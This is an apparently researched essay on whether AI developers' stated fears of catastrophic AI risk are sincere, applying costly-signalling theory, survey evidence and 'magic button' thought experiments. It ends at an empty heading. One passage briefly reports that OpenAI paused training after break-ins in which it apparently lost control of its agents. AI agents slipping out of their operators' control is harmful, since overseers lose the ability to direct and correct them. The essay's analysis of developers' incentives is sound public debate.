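# Tests of whether professed concern about catastrophic AI risk is sincere

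## What would a test of sincerity have to show?

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems say the technology could wipe out humanity, yet they keep building it. This has long puzzled people in the field, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned with a warning and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, influential figures had said similar things for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Geoffrey Hinton,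 a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Anthropic kept building AI and was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Much of the commentary treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. The catastrophic risk their staff talk about covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control and harm on a comparable scale. A person's stated probability of such an outcome is their "p(doom)". An outsider who hears a p(doom) of 25% from someone at a frontier developer can judge that person's sincerity only by what they do, such as what they sign, buy, sell, give up, promise and say to other audiences. Whether this evidence can settle the question depends first on what "sincere"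 means.

### Four things that "sincere" runs together

A person can believe the risk is real, care about it, be willing to give something up to act on it, and be honest with themselves about their motives. People usually treat these as one thing, but each can be present without the others.

Someone may give a figure of 10% in good faith without having estimated it as an actuary would. Axios noted that inside a lab, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Belief without caring is rarer but possible, for instance in someone who expects machines to replace humanity and doesn't mind. It is common to believe and care without being willing to make sacrifices. Many smokers accept the statistics on lung cancer and dread the disease, but still smoke. Self-deception is hard to detect, because a person whose salary has shaped their opinion without their noticing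 would pass a lie detector test.

Sincere concern in the full sense includes the first three: believing that the risk is real, caring about it, and being disposed to act on it even at some personal sacrifice. A bet on catastrophe, if the winnings could be collected, would mostly test belief, since someone can expect a catastrophe and bet on it without caring about it. Giving away a fortune to reduce the risk would be evidence of all three, but a refusal would not show which one is missing.

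A test must also distinguish sincerity from accuracy, since someone can be sincere but wrong about AI, or warn of extinction only to impress investors and happen to be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, make this point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. In their view, people have to study the technology to find out about the danger, and arguing over executives' schemes distracts from that.

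This seems right about the danger itself but a little hasty about the evidence for it. Most people can't assess the technical arguments, so they rely on testimony. If the people closest to the systems are sincerely frightened, their fear is some evidence of danger, because they may have seen things outsiders haven't. If they are pretending, their testimony no longer counts as evidence, but the technical arguments are as strong as before. A finding of insincerity would therefore remove one reason for worry without giving a reason for calm. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this, allowing that a profit motive bears "a little" on how far to trust the executives.

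### When an act counts as evidence

An act is evidence of sincerity only if sincere people are more likely to do it than insincere ones. How admirable or dramatic the act is matters only if it affects that difference.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 sincere developers and 1,000 insincere ones, and an observer can't tell which are which. If 900 of the sincere developers sign an open letter about extinction risk, and 600 of the insincere ones also sign because it's good publicity and everyone else is signing, then 900 of the 1,500 signatories are sincere. A signature therefore raises the observer's belief that a developer is sincere from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the act is giving up most of one's wealth to reduce the risk. Only 100 of the sincere developers do it, because most people with real convictions still don't want to give up that much, and 5 of the insincere ones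 do it for other reasons. Of the 105 who give, 100 are sincere, so giving raises the observer's belief from 50% to about 95%.

| Act (invented figures) | Sincere who do it | Insincere who do it | Belief in sincerity if the person does it | Belief if the person doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a letter | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Gives up most of their wealth | 10% | 0.5% | about 95% | about 47% |

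People tend to misread the last column. Of the 1,895 developers who keep their money, 900 are sincere, so keeping it lowers the observer's belief only from 50% to about 47%. Failing a hard test is therefore very weak evidence of insincerity, even though passing it is strong evidence of sincerity. The letter has roughly the reverse pattern: signing raises the observer's belief by ten points, while refusing to sign something so easy lowers it by thirty. Critics who point out that some worried executive hasn't given away a fortune are therefore offering very little evidence, at least on numbers like these.

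If someone failed ten independent tests as badly as the wealth test, belief in their sincerity would fall to about 27%. But the tests probably wouldn't be independent, because a person who thinks their money can't reduce the risk will decline all ten for the same reason. The nine later refusals would then add no evidence to the first.

The arithmetic is less reliable than it looks for two other reasons. First, the result depends on the starting point. A sceptic who begins at 10% and sees someone give up most of their wealth arrives at about 69%, while an open-minded observer reaches 95% on the same evidence. Second, the strong result for the hard test depends almost entirely on the smallest number in the table, which is also the one an outsider is least able to estimate. If 5% of insincere people would make the sacrifice (for fame, say, or because they were leaving anyway) instead of 0.5%,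 the 95% falls to 67%.

Figures of this kind are hard to find. Climate science offers a near comparison, because its researchers also warn of a danger that their own conduct adds to. *Climate actions by climate and non-climate researchers* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Haslbeck, 2024) reports a survey of 9,220 researchers in 115 countries. Climate researchers reported considerably more advocacy and activism than researchers in other fields, but their lead in high-impact changes to their own lives was smaller. So the acts that required giving up more private comfort separated the two groups less well than the public acts did. The comparison is rough, because it is between people who study the problem and people who don't, and the data are self-reported. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more personal sacrifices distinguish people better. *Going Beyond Research*, a conference abstract on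 a large survey of scientists that found the same pattern, lists barriers to advocacy and protest. Some, such as low levels of worry, bear on sincerity, but others, such as lack of time, fear of losing credibility or doubt that acting would do any good, can stop a person who worries a great deal.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it burdens the speaker equally whether it is true or false. A p(doom) given in an interview is close to a pure case. The standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, has a speaker with private knowledge and a listener who must act on what the speaker says, and the two want somewhat different things. Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative, and that how much it conveys depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

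Their best-known example fits this case quite well. Suppose the speaker's honest p(doom) is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were ten points higher. If listeners took exact figures at face value, every speaker would add ten points. Listeners would learn to subtract ten, speakers would add more, and exact figures would become uninformative. The speaker can credibly convey only whether the figure is below or above 30%. A listener who hears "below 30%" acts on 15%, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above 30%" acts on 65%. A speaker whose honest figure is exactly 30% would like the listener to act on 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so nobody on either side of the line gains by switching messages. Once the desired exaggeration reaches 25 points, even this distinction stops being credible and the listener learns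 nothing.

The model also assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased, which isn't obvious with AI companies. A developer may want its technology to sound powerful when courting investors but harmless when facing regulators.

A signal can get past this if it is harder to fake than to send honestly. Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973 with a model of the job market. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell which is which. Schooling teaches nothing useful in the model, but a unit of it costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones only half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A strong worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 paid to those who don't. A weak worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and is better off not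 studying. Only the strong workers study, so the employer can tell the two groups apart by their schooling. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect, because everybody would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if it is more worthwhile to sincere people than to insincere ones, however large it is. The sacrifice can be the same for everyone, provided people differ in how much they want what it gets them. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling*, a teaching page on conflict between states, describes this case, in which those who care less about an issue won't make the sacrifice, so making it reveals who cares. Similarly, a sincere and an insincere person who each give up a million dollars in AI shares lose the same amount, but the sincere person also gets what they see as a slightly lower chance of everyone dying.

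That last step tacitly assumes that the sincere person expects the sacrifice to help, and much of the dispute about AI developers depends on this assumption. Someone who is terrified of AI, but convinced that a less careful rival would take their place the day after they quit, has as much to lose by quitting as a fraud does and sees as little to gain, so quitting no longer distinguishes the sincere person from the fraud.

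Political scientists have developed the idea furthest, since governments have strong reasons to bluff. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people can't credibly convey private information in words when others know they have a motive to misrepresent it. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. The kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost.

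- Tying hands means making a public commitment that will hurt to break. A developer might promise publicly to test and evaluate its models. The promise costs almost nothing on the day, so it is informative only if somebody would notice a breach and make the developer suffer for it.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, whatever happens afterwards. One example is a large investment in facilities for testing AI systems. The question to ask is whether a company with no interest in safety would have wanted the facilities anyway, to make better products.
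- Instalment costs fall due later and keep falling due. Accounting tools that track how data centres use their AI chips are an example. An insincere sender can stop paying once attention has moved on, so the evidence builds up with time and is thin at first.
- Reducible costs fall at the start, but the sender can win them back depending on what it does next. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can understand. A developer that really uses the understanding to build more carefully may recover the outlay, and one that wanted only the announcement won't. This is probably the nearest of the four to Spence's diplomas, since the honest sender ends up paying less.

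CSET adds that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may assess costs differently from governments. The second point matters for frontier developers because a sum that would look like a painful sacrifice from a ministry can be negligible, or a recruiting expense, for a company that may be worth $2 trillion.

### How audiences apply such tests

People judge whether someone practises what they preach without needing a theory, and the best experimental evidence on these judgments again comes from climate science. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys of Americans. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) gives the number of participants as about 3,000, while Grist reported almost 5,000. Each participant read about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk advising the audience to fly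 less, save energy at home and use public transport. The story then continued in one of 18 randomly assigned ways. In some versions the researcher had a modest house, a low energy bill and efficient appliances, and in others a large house, a high bill and no efficient appliances.

Participants then rated six statements about the researcher, including that the researcher's "advocacy is sincere", and the team combined the answers into a credibility score from −1 to +1. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) later restated the result that the frugal researcher scored +0.55 and the profligate one 0.00 when the facts came out through a question from the audience. Under 30% of the participants who found the researcher least credible said they intended to save energy at home, compared with nearly 90% of those who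 found the researcher most credible.

The 2019 paper repeated the test on 3,646 people and found much the same gap, +0.51 against +0.07. This time the researcher also recommended a public policy, such as a carbon tax. When the researcher's home was wasteful, support for most of the policies was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale, but there was no reliable difference in support for renewable energy, the most popular policy.

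These effects are large, but the headline numbers need some care. One of the six statements is about whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with the advice, which is almost a check that the participant read the story, so part of the gap is built in. The rise from 30% to 90% compares participants by how credible they found the researcher, not by which story they were given, and people already keen to save energy may rate climate researchers more generously. The 0.2-point difference on policy is a direct effect of the story, so it is a better guide to how much hypocrisy hurts the cause. The participants in the 2019 study were also younger and more liberal than Americans overall, and nobody checked what they did afterwards.

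Participants did seem to follow something like the rule about likelihoods. They penalized researchers more for a wasteful home than for frequent flying, although flying is the bigger part of a researcher's footprint. Grist reported that Attari suspects people see flying as a job requirement and the house as a free choice. If so, they reasoned well, because sincere and insincere researchers both have to fly to conferences, so flying doesn't distinguish them.

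Other results fit the rule badly. In a second experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described researchers who had mended their ways. Credibility recovered almost completely, even for one who had kept the big house and only fitted efficient light bulbs and turned down the heating, which an insincere person could do in an afternoon. For *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) recruited 2,362 people to judge an advocate of renewable energy who was either an expert or a neighbour. Inconsistency hurt the expert far more. But an advocate in the top 1% for household efficiency, who never flew and ate no meat or cheese, did no better than one in the top half who had only cut down, and if anything did marginally worse. If harder tests gave stronger proof, the stricter life should have been more convincing, but audiences seem to find it off-putting.

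They are better at keeping sincerity apart from accuracy. Westlake, Demski and Pidgeon (2024), in *Leading by example from high-status individuals*, surveyed 1,267 British adults. About a fifth were a control group and read a report that featured no leader. The other 1,000 or so read about a politician or celebrity who called for action on climate change and who, when asked about their own habits, said either that they had followed the advice for two years or that they hadn't started yet. Readers rated whether the leader cares about climate change and believes it is serious, on a scale from −3 to +3. Leaders who had acted scored 2.20, and those who hadn't scored −0.09. Yet readers were no more inclined to think that the leaders who hadn't acted were exaggerating the problem, and readers' own concern about the climate didn't change by any reliable amount. Climate change was a familiar subject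 on which most of them had already made up their minds. Far fewer people have a settled view on extinction by AI, so doubts about the messenger might extend to the message.

Attari came to think that the advice to practise what one preaches was incomplete, because the demand has no natural stopping point. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, Attari described being vegetarian, having no children, living close to work and turning down some invitations to speak, but still flying, because giving it up would probably damage Attari's career and mean not seeing friends and family. An audience member can still ask a speaker who has made all these changes about the remaining flights.

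## What do thought experiments with a personal cost reveal?

On the weekend of 25 July 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon imagined being able to slow AI development everywhere at once, and wrote "i would likely press that magic button". Roon argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, was suddenly going very fast. The best researchers roon knew were getting through ten times as much as two years earlier, so six months of their work at the current level of AI capability would, in roon's view, make the world "vastly safer". Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) reproduces the argument.

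Real sacrifices are hard to interpret because there is nearly always a respectable reason for not making them, such as the fear that a less careful rival would carry on. An imaginary button can remove such reasons one at a time. Roon's version removes the rivals, but it also removes the personal sacrifice, since whoever presses it keeps their job and their shares. Saying that one would press it is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. Roon's answer still risked criticism, because people who want AI to go faster are loud online, and Mowshowitz gives roon credit for speaking up knowing how they would react. Within days roon had also signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down, as Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports.

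### The charge of hypocrisy

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, replied that anyone at a leading lab who fantasizes about a global pause should leave the company or the field immediately, and is a "blatant moral hypocrite" if they don't. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, parodied this argument by saying that anyone who fantasizes about global peace must disarm unilaterally or be a hypocrite too. Mowshowitz agrees with Eth because he sees a big difference between thinking everyone should make a sacrifice and making it first with no expectation that anyone will follow.

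The parody defeats Thierer's inference, because someone can consistently want everyone to stop without wanting to stop alone. It is a weaker analogy for what Thierer wants people to do. A country that disarms alone may get invaded, whereas an engineer who resigns from OpenAI loses a salary and perhaps some shares, and OpenAI, with roughly 10,000 staff, barely slows down. A closer comparison might be a weapons engineer who favours a disarmament treaty. Most people wouldn't call that engineer a hypocrite for keeping the job, but they would probably ask whether the work made weapons safer or more destructive.

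The same dispute appeared before roon's post in *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online exchange in which one participant put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% but still argued against quitting. The participant reasoned that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable and would care far less about the danger, so humanity was better off if worried staff stayed until there were enough of them to press their bosses for a pause. Another participant suggested a strike instead and was told that striking at that point would only get people fired.

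*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found much the same combination of views in the online rationalist community, where worry about AI is common, so this may not be just what people with large salaries tell themselves. Overall, respondents preferred a global pause, now or soon. They also agreed fairly strongly that it was all right to work on safety at an AI lab, even one of the less safe ones, and that it was all right to pay for AI but not to invest in it. Some respondents may work at labs, and the result covers only safety jobs. Still, it suggests that many people see no hypocrisy in wanting a pause while working on safety at a lab, even when they object to investing in AI, a stance that could cost them money.

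### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Mowshowitz describes the developers' situation as a stag hunt, a game named after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both hold their positions, but either can catch a hare alone. If one runs off after a hare, the other goes hungry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma instead. With two developers, the two games can differ in a single number. The figures here are invented and show how good each outcome is for the developer who is choosing.

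| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 3 in a stag hunt, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a developer who is sure the rival will slow does best to slow too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3, but one who is sure the rival will race does best to race, for 2 instead of 0. The choice therefore depends on how much the developer trusts the rival, and with these payoffs slowing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival slows is above two-thirds. That threshold is harder to meet with more rivals if any one of them can end the pause by racing. Suppose there are four, and the developer is 90% confident in each of them independently. The chance that all four slow is just under 66%, so the developer races.

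In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Even complete trust wouldn't stop a developer from racing, because one who knew the rival had stopped would still race to get the payoff of 5.

Whether the number is 3 or 5 depends on how a developer rates being the only one still racing. A developer who thinks the technology could kill everyone, whoever builds it, will rate that outcome low, and one who mainly sees a prize will rate it high. So which game developers are playing depends partly on whether they mean what they say about the risk.

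A developer's willingness to press the magic button doesn't show which of the two games it is in. The button moves everyone from racing to slowing, which raises the developer's payoff from 2 to 4 in both games. Even a developer who would break any agreement as soon as the others had stopped would press it. A better question is what the developer would do if all its rivals had already stopped and it was free to carry on.

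### "I think so"

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has answered a question similar to these thought experiments. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis replied, and he described his long-standing hope that the best scientists would take the final steps together in an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Transformer reported that Hassabis had said on a different Davos panel that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had agreed, saying "I would prefer that." Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

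In a newsletter quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright pointed out that this was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon. That seems fair. Hassabis was also answering a question about advocacy, and saying one would advocate a pause is weaker than making a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or stop if others do the same.

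Some older evidence bears on what Hassabis meant. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he later gave two reasons. One was that only the signatories would have stopped, which is consistent with his Davos answer. The other was that a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and a lone programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre by the time it ended. That objection also applies to a pause that everyone joins, so it does not fit easily with "I think so". Hassabis may have changed his mind, or may have been thinking of a shorter pause.

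Other chief executives may feel the same way. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 to demand a halt, replied to roon that he had seen private messages in which two of the four leading AI chief executives said roughly the same thing. Private messages can be better evidence than interviews, because there is no audience of investors or voters to please. But Trazzi did not name the executives or publish the messages, and an executive writing to someone worried about AI has an obvious reason to sound sympathetic.

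One executive's answer also doesn't commit a company. Seb Krier, who leads work on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, responded to roon's post with a cartoon mocking people who call for a pause. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, complained that nobody could now tell whether Hassabis's answer was the company's position. The cartoon may have been only a joke, but Shapira's question was reasonable.

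If several of the most powerful people in the industry would press the button, one might expect them to work hard to make a coordinated stop possible. They are rich and well connected, and they can reach one another. They would face real obstacles, including competition law, the difficulty of checking that everyone has stopped, and China. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the view that coordinating anything with the whole world "seems wildly tricky" among the standard objections to slowing down. But if an executive says that coordination is the only obstacle and then does little about it, that is a reason to doubt that they would press the button.

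By the summer of 2026 there was slightly more evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that the company had talked to the White House about the "need to pace" AI, though he rejected the word "deceleration". Semafor reported that Hassabis wanted the US to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown possible if it found major risks. These are still only statements, but a 30-day wait would hold back Google's own launches if Congress adopted the idea.

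### Changing the button

A few changes make the magic button thought experiment more useful. Nobody seems to have put the following versions to people at frontier developers, so the answers in the table are predictions of what each motive would lead someone to say. All three people in the table believe the risk is real, but one is attached to their money, one fears careless rivals, and one wants to be the person who builds the technology.

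| Button | Attached to money | Afraid of careless rivals | Wants to be the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free: everyone slows, and the presser loses nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costly: everyone slows, and the presser loses their shares and position | No | Yes | No |
| Solo: only the presser's company stops, and the presser loses both | No | No | No |
| Handover: a more careful rival takes the lead, and the presser loses both | No | Yes | No |
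| Paid handover: the same, but the presser gets the full value of the shares | Yes | Yes | No |

Everyone agrees to press the free button and refuses to press the solo button, so neither answer is strong evidence of motive. Even someone with no worries about AI might press the free button to win approval. Yet these are the two buttons people argue about. Roon and Hassabis said yes to something like the free button, and their supporters took this as proof of good faith. Critics who demand that a worried company stop are asking it to press the solo button, and they treat its refusal as proof of bad faith.

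The costly button differs from the free one only in its effect on the person pressing it, so someone who would press only the free one is putting their own money or position ahead of the slowdown. Calling this greed is perhaps harsh when the money is someone's life savings, but it is the motive critics usually have in mind.

The most likely reason to press the costly button but refuse the solo one is fear of rivals, because the personal loss is the same in both. Anthropic has explained its own conduct this way, and Lawfare quotes it as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported experts as saying that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Companies do sometimes press a weak version of the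 solo button. According to Axios, Altman said that the July break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But a developer that has just lost control of its agents has selfish reasons to stop for a while.

The handover button tests whether a fear of careless rivals is really about carelessness. If it is, the fear should mostly go away when the rival is more careful. Someone who still refuses to hand over may be protecting their money, which the paid version is meant to rule out. A person who accepted the paid handover would give up only the chance to build the AI themselves. OpenAI's charter promises something close to a handover if a safety-minded rival comes near to building human-level AI first.

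Someone might refuse the paid handover not out of vanity but because they sincerely think their own company is the most careful. That can be true of one company at most. If five developers all refuse for this reason, at least four are mistaken, and it would be a strange coincidence if all four had made the mistake that lets them keep building. The test works better when the questioner names a rival and asks what that rival would have to do to qualify.

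### A board that is nearly certain

The solo button becomes informative again if the danger is high enough. Suppose Google DeepMind is about to start a training run, and Hassabis convinces the board of its parent company, Alphabet, that the resulting system will almost certainly kill everyone, including them. Competitors are close behind. It is hard to imagine the directors voting to go ahead. They would have to disbelieve the warning after all, not mind the end of humanity, or think that a rival was bound to kill them anyway. Even the threat from a rival would give them no reason to die sooner.

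The race justification is the argument that a careful developer should keep building because less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. Its strength depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds the system itself and 20% if a rival does, and thinks the rival is 80% likely to go ahead. Stopping leaves a 16% risk, which is worse than 10%, so by this argument the developer should continue. But if the developer puts its own risk at 95%, a rival can't be much more dangerous, so continuing makes sense only if the rival is at least 95% likely to build the system too.

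A completely selfish board would also stop, so a promise to stop under these conditions is not evidence of concern for other people. But it does show that most developers must have a threshold. If they would stop alone at 95% but not at 10%, they would change their minds at some figure in between, and an executive who named that figure in advance would give outsiders something to check. In practice, a board is very unlikely to hear an estimate as clear as 95%. It would more probably hear that the estimate had gone from 10% to 15%, that half the staff disagreed, and that a competitor had just released a better model.

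### What self-interest would pay

To use the costly button as a test, one needs to know how much a person would pay for purely selfish reasons. A useful guide is the "value of a statistical life", which US government agencies use when they weigh up safety rules. It comes largely from studies of how much extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. This means that a typical American would give up about $1,320 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, not that anyone would agree to die for $13.2 million.

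At the same rate, cutting one's own risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $130,000. So if an AI researcher gives up $130,000 and believes this lowers the risk of extinction by one point, they have done no more than a typical person would to protect themselves. If they think a button would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, they should be willing to pay about $660,000 to press it, even if they care only about themselves.

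Even these sums are probably too low for people at frontier developers, because richer people will pay more for safety. In its yearly updates, the Department assumes that the value rises in proportion to income, which would mean that someone who earns ten times the average would pay about $1.3 million per point. The method also becomes unreliable for large risks, because it is based on choices about tiny ones and people can't keep paying at the same rate once their money runs out.

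For founders with billions, it is easier to compare life with the fortune to life without it. Suppose the button removes a 10% risk of extinction but costs the founder their fortune. Not pressing gives a 90% chance of life with the fortune, while pressing guarantees life without it. If death counts as zero, a selfish founder should press unless the fortune makes life more than about 11% better, because 1 divided by 0.9 is about 1.11. If the risk is 25%, the threshold is about 33%. A founder who would still have $10 million left might find it hard to argue that the lost billions made life that much better.

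Selfishness about money probably doesn't fully explain why a billionaire who puts the risk at 25% and thinks the button would work still refuses to press it. Either they don't believe the 25% in the way they believe a car might hit them, or their position matters enormously to them. Pressing the button is good evidence that someone believes in the risk, but it doesn't show that they care about anyone else.

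Testing for that requires a risk that doesn't threaten the person paying. One could ask how much they would give to lower the chance of an extinction that could happen only after 2150, when they and probably their children will be dead. But the right answer soon becomes absurdly large. Someone who valued each other American's life at only a thousandth of their own would, at the official rate, value a cut of one percentage point in the risk to everyone in the country at about $45 billion. Hardly anyone acts as though they accept this, including people who give generously, so an ordinarily decent person could fail the test.

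### Whether people do what they say

A more basic problem is that people are bad at predicting their own sacrifices. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen, Stevens and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that had used the same method to ask for imagined and real payments. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times as much as they really did. A few very large gaps raised the average to about 2.6. For the researcher who says they would give $130,000, the median ratio implies a real payment of about $96,000, and the average implies $50,000.

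This bias is less serious than one might fear, but the studies mostly concern small sums, so their findings may not apply to a fortune in AI shares. Murphy and colleagues also found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay, as a lower risk of extinction would.

The gap can be far wider when the choice is moral. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs, Evans and colleagues let people earn up to £20 over a series of rounds. In each round, a participant could keep the money while another person received an electric shock, or give up some of it to make the shock milder. When the researchers described this as a bare hypothetical, 64% of people said they would never hurt someone for the money. When the money was real and participants believed the shocks were too, 96% kept at least some of it.

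The study was small, and £20 is far less than a founder's fortune. But in a second experiment, the researchers gave people progressively more detail about the imaginary situation, including what they stood to gain, and their answers moved closer to what people did in the real one. "Would you press a magic button?" gives almost no detail, so it would be better to ask an employee about their own shares, at the current price, in the month before they can sell them.

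Imagined choices can understate how readily people act to prevent harm. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave participants a button that would apparently redirect a painful shock from five mice to a single mouse in another cage. (No mouse was actually shocked.) Of the participants who had the mice in front of them, 84% pressed it, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. But participants gave up nothing by pressing, so the test is more like the free button than the costly one. People may underestimate how readily they would step in to prevent harm and overestimate how much they would give up to do it.

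One fairly simple correction is to ask people how sure they are of their answer. In *Eliciting Willingness to Pay Without Bias* (2008), Blumenschein and colleagues offered people with diabetes a programme to help manage the disease, asking some to buy it and others only whether they would. As usual, people said yes more often when the offer was hypothetical. But when the researchers counted only those who said they were "definitely sure", the hypothetical purchases matched the real ones. By that standard, Roon's "likely" and Hassabis's "I think so" would both count as a no. That is probably too strict for a social media post and a live interview, where people hedge out of habit, but someone could easily ask them how sure they are.

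A better correction would be to make the choice real. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests that individual researchers take on some personal risk by pledging to stop work if enough of their colleagues pledge the same. Signing would immediately be awkward with an employer, and the researcher could lose their job if the condition were ever met. How much a signature proved would depend on the condition. A researcher who agreed to stop once 95% of the world's AI researchers had signed would be risking almost nothing, so signing would prove little more than pressing a hypothetical button that carries no personal risk. Agreeing to stop at 20% would be riskier, because most of the field would still be working.

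## Can someone sincerely fear the technology and still build it?

The most common test of sincerity rests on the argument that people at frontier developers would stop building the technology if they believed their own warnings. In June 2023, a week after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, Daniel Eth (2023) noted in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* that the apparent contradiction was pushing people towards near-conspiratorial theories about the signatories' motives. In April 2026, Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* gave readers the choice of dismissing Sam Altman as unserious or taking the chief executives at their word and asking what to do about it.

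Whether there really is a contradiction depends on what a person gains by staying and how much difference their own work makes.

### What staying reveals

Let B be what someone gains by keeping their job, d the amount by which their own work raises the chance of catastrophe, and V the value in money that they put on avoiding the catastrophe. They stay if

B > d × V.

V scales up what people would pay to avoid small risks, and isn't a sum that anyone could actually pay. Someone who would pay $1,000 to cut the chance of catastrophe by one in a million has a V of $1 billion.

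Two people whose work adds the same amount of risk, d, face the same decision, even if one puts the overall probability of catastrophe, p(doom), at 50% and the other at 5%. p(doom) does affect d, since speeding up a more dangerous technology does more harm. But a tenfold difference in p(doom) might change d about tenfold, whereas an engineer's d and a chief executive's could easily differ by a factor of ten thousand.

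The figures below are invented. The last column divides V by the eight billion people alive.

| Person | B | d | Stays unless V exceeds | Per person alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $20 million | one in a million | $20 trillion | $2,500 |
| Chief executive | $10 billion | 1% | $1 trillion | $125 |
| Chief executive who keeps $9 billion after leaving | $1 billion | 1% | $100 billion | $12.50 |

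The engineer stays unless they value each stranger's life at more than about $2,500. Many people would say they value a life at more than that, but few give money away as if they did. So the engineer's decision to stay shows only that they are about as selfish as most people, and it isn't evidence of whether they believe in the risk.

The chief executive is harder to excuse, because $125 is a very low price for a life. The third row may be the more realistic one, since executives who resign generally keep the shares they already own. In the last section's example, someone who values each other American's life at a thousandth of their own has a V of about $4.5 trillion. That person would stay in the engineer's position but resign from the chief executive's.

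AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, makes the same point without the algebra. In one of its examples, a person can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. They believe such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and they care about that, but one more customer makes little difference and they aren't willing to spend the extra money. In another, someone must decide whether to release the largest model yet, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. Calling off the release would wreck their career, and they value humanity's future at less than ten careers. By the inequality, they would go ahead even if they valued it at 99 careers.

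Part of that analysis is out of date. AI Impacts expected that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it, so the people deciding could enjoy the benefits first. Anthropic staff's warnings in September 2026 concerned the next ten years. A young engineer who believes them has to count their own life among the possible losses. But if staying raises the risk by one in a million, a life valued at $13.2 million adds only about $13 to the cost of staying.

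### Replaceable engineers and powerful executives

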